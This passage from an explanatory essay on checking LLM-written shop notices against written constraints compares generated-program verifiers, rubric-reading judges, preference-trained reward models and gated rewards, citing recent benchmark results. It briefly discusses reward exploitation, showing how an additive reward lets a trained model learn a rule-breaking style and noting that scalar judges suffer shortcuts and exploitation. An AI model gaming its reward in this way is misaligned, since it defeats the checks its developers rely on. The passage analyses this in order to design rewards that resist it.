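Generated programs have a clearer advantage where the constraints are measurable. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, built checkers for furnished rooms and posters. A user describes the layout and marks about ten examples as right or wrong. GPT-5.4 then writes 50 programs that can query positions, sizes, directions and overlaps. Because each program checks the description imperfectly, the system uses the user's labels and the programs' votes on unlabelled layouts to learn how much weight to give each program.

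Across 26 tasks, the programs' F1 was 1.2 to 7 times that of a group of language models judging the layouts directly. The factor of 7 comes from one way of combining votes, logistic regression, which did especially badly with the language models' votes on rooms (0.11, against 0.77 for the programs). A fairer comparison uses each side's best method, which gives the programs 0.84 against 0.49 on rooms (1.7 times as high) and 0.79 against 0.59 on posters (1.3 times).

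The results also depend on how the system combines the programs' votes. A simple majority did well on most tasks but had an F1 of only 0.06 on one poster task. Majority voting generally did worse when many of the programs rejected correct layouts, which is likely when the ten labelled examples include almost no correct ones. A shop whose drafts mostly comply would instead have too few violations among its examples.

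The programs had an advantage because they used exact coordinates, which language models estimate badly from a picture or a list of numbers. Constraint A is similar because a program can count words exactly, but constraint C involves nothing exact to measure, so 50 programs looking for health claims would probably miss the same ones as a single word list.

### A judge that reads the rubric

A model can also read the whole rubric each time it judges. If the shop decides that "a soothing cup" counts as a health claim, it adds a sentence to the rubric, and the judge can apply the new rule to the next notice. A preference-trained judge would need new pairs, more training and more tests.

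In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good rubric helps. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses with complex instructions, flawed reasoning, or a worse response that looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. Several models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

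| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Three preference-trained scalar judges scored between 47.1% and 50.3%, no better than guessing. These scores don't represent everyday accuracy, because the benchmark includes pairs chosen to fool anyone who judges by appearance. The scalar judges also didn't have the information in the experts' rubrics about what a good response needs. A judge trained on pairs labelled with those rubrics might have done much better.

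The models' own rubrics were poor mainly because they listed the wrong things. Depending on the method, they included 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the items they listed matched none of the experts' criteria. Generating more rubrics or revising them several times didn't help, but just two of the experts' criteria, picked at random, raised Gemini-3-Flash to 75.4%. The shop already has its three constraints in writing, so the last column is the relevant one.

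A team without a written rubric could try to extract one from preference pairs. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that does this without training a model. For each labelled pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the choice, and the method checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred response. If not, the model revises them. The method then keeps a small set of criteria that differ as much as possible from each other and groups them under five headings.

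With a rubric learned from only 70 pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 78.20% for a reward model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million pairs. But Qwen3-8B scored about 74.4% without a rubric, so the 70 pairs account for only about 6.5 points of its score. On the harder pairs in *RubricBench*, Auto-Rubric with Gemini-3-Flash reached only 56.8%, almost the same as that model without a rubric. Like other rubrics learned from labels, this one could end up rewarding health claims.

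### Reading a rule and applying it

Even with the experts' rubrics, the best judge in *RubricBench* got about 15% of pairs wrong. Some of those pairs are debatable, but in others the judge applied the rubric incorrectly. One rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge identified that a response failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, every criterion was compulsory, but the judge counted how many each response met and chose the one that met more.

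The remedy is to have the model answer only the separate questions and have code combine the answers. If the model detects a health claim in a notice, the code fails the notice, no matter how charming it is.

A judge's answers can also depend on how the rubric numbers its levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven judges the same rubrics twice, once with 5 as the best score and once with 1 as the best, leaving the descriptions unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a response a 5 the first time and a 1 the second. Since models don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the original rubric a second time and measured

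$$\Delta = \text{agreement between two identical runs} - \text{agreement after reversing the scale}.$$

On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time, but only 80.8% after the reversal, a drop (Δ) of 0.169. GPT-5.4's agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. The two models looked almost equally reliable after the reversal, but the numbering had affected Gemma far more. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.02 in 30 of 35 cases. Many of the score changes may be only one point, which would matter little for an average but could move a notice across a cutoff.

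Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging. For C, the shop can avoid the scale by asking a yes-or-no question. It should still test the wording by asking whether the notice makes a health claim and, separately, whether it is free of health claims. If the two answers conflict, a person should read the notice.

Asking about several constraints in one call saves money, but the answers may influence each other. *VerIF* asks about all the soft constraints at once, and its developers suspect that this is why Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length, was a much worse verifier than QwQ-32B. IF-Critic, though, did better with the whole checklist at once. The shop can test its own reader by asking about C alone and then alongside other questions. If more verdicts change than when it repeats the same question, the other questions are affecting the answer.

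### Constraints as gates

Once the shop has separate answers, it has to combine them with any quality score. Adding them brings back the weighted-sum problem. RewardAgent gives a notice one point for compliance if it meets both A and B, and half a point if it meets only one. The overlong notice still wins if the preference-trained judge scores it more than half a point higher. *VerIF* averages its two halves, so a notice with the right length and price that also makes a health claim earns 0.5. The paper mentions multiplying them instead, which would give that notice 0, but all its experiments use the average.

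An earlier OpenAI paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), also added scores together. A language model graded short statements about a response, such as "the refusal is judgmental", and the method added the weighted grades to the score from a preference-trained reward model. The developers fitted the weights so that the total ranked example responses in the intended order. This makes quality less likely to outweigh a violation, but only for responses like the examples.

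A gate, by contrast, gives no credit for quality to a notice that fails *f*. In ranking, this is enough to put every compliant draft above every non-compliant one. In training, the size of the drop in score also matters. The bold style from earlier breaks the rule half the time by making a health claim, while the plain style always complies. Suppose their notices have a quality of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a compliant notice receives its quality as its score and a failing one receives 0, the bold style averages 0.45 and the plain style 0.30, so the model learns the bold style.

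The shop can fix this by paying a fixed amount for compliance as well:

$$\text{reward} = f \times (k + q).$$

With *k* = 1, the plain style averages 1.30 and the bold style 0.95. In this example, the plain style is better for any *k* above 0.3. If the shop instead added *k* for compliance and rewarded quality whether or not the copy complied, *k* would have to exceed 1.2 for the plain style to be better, because the health claims would still score 0.9 for their charm.

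Raw quality scores from a preference-trained judge can be negative, and a compliant notice with a score below −*k* would earn less than a failing one. The scores can also shift from prompt to prompt. Ranking the compliant drafts for each prompt and converting the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1 solves both problems.

Gates also have drawbacks. Any mistake in *f* decides the reward, so if the code can't parse "eight dollars", even the best notice in the batch gets zero. Gates also give GRPO no signal when every draft fails, so the shop may want to give failing notices a little credit for each constraint they meet, keeping the total well below the reward for a compliant notice.

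### Choosing between them

The options compare as follows for the tea notice:

| Option | Cost of each verdict | What it can decide | How it tends to fail | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for each constraint | Almost nothing | A and most of B | Formats that its author didn't foresee | Read the code and test it |
| Code, plus a model that answers one question about C | One model call | A, B and C | Borderline meanings, or mistakes in the code | Test the code, and compare the model's answers with people's |
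| A committee of generated programs | Almost nothing after setup | Whatever measurable features can capture | Features that usually go with the constraint but aren't the constraint | Read each program, though the combined vote is harder to follow |
| A model that reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict | One longer model call | A if it counts in writing, B and C | Excuses a violation, or reacts to numbering and wording | Read its reasons, which may contradict its verdict |
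| A preference-trained scalar judge | One short model call | Whatever its training pairs taught it | Shortcuts, shifting cutoffs and exploitation | Test its verdicts |

Code plus one question to a model about C is the strongest option for enforcing the constraints. It needs at most one model call per notice, and none if the notice has already failed A or B. For the first two options, someone has to write and maintain the rules, which is harder for a service that accepts any prompt. In such a service, a pipeline like NSVIF or a judge that reads the user's instruction has to find the constraints first, and may miss some.

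A preference-trained judge is still the best choice for qualities that *f* doesn't check. *f* can't determine which of two compliant notices will sell more tea, and the owner may recognise the shop's voice without being able to describe it in a rubric, but people can still compare notices on such qualities. In *VerIF*, constraint training alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, well below the 39.9 scored by TULU 3, which started from the same model but also learned from about 271,000 preference pairs. TULU 3 learned from the pairs directly, without a judge, so this is evidence for the value of preferences more than for any particular way of using them.

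The shop can use both the judge and *f* without running many checks. It writes 16 drafts, has the judge rank them by quality, and runs *f* from the top of the list until a draft passes. If 80% of drafts comply and the ranking is unrelated to compliance, this takes about 1.25 checks on average instead of 16. If the judge ranks drafts with health claims higher, the shop runs a few more checks, but no draft reaches the shelf without passing *f*.
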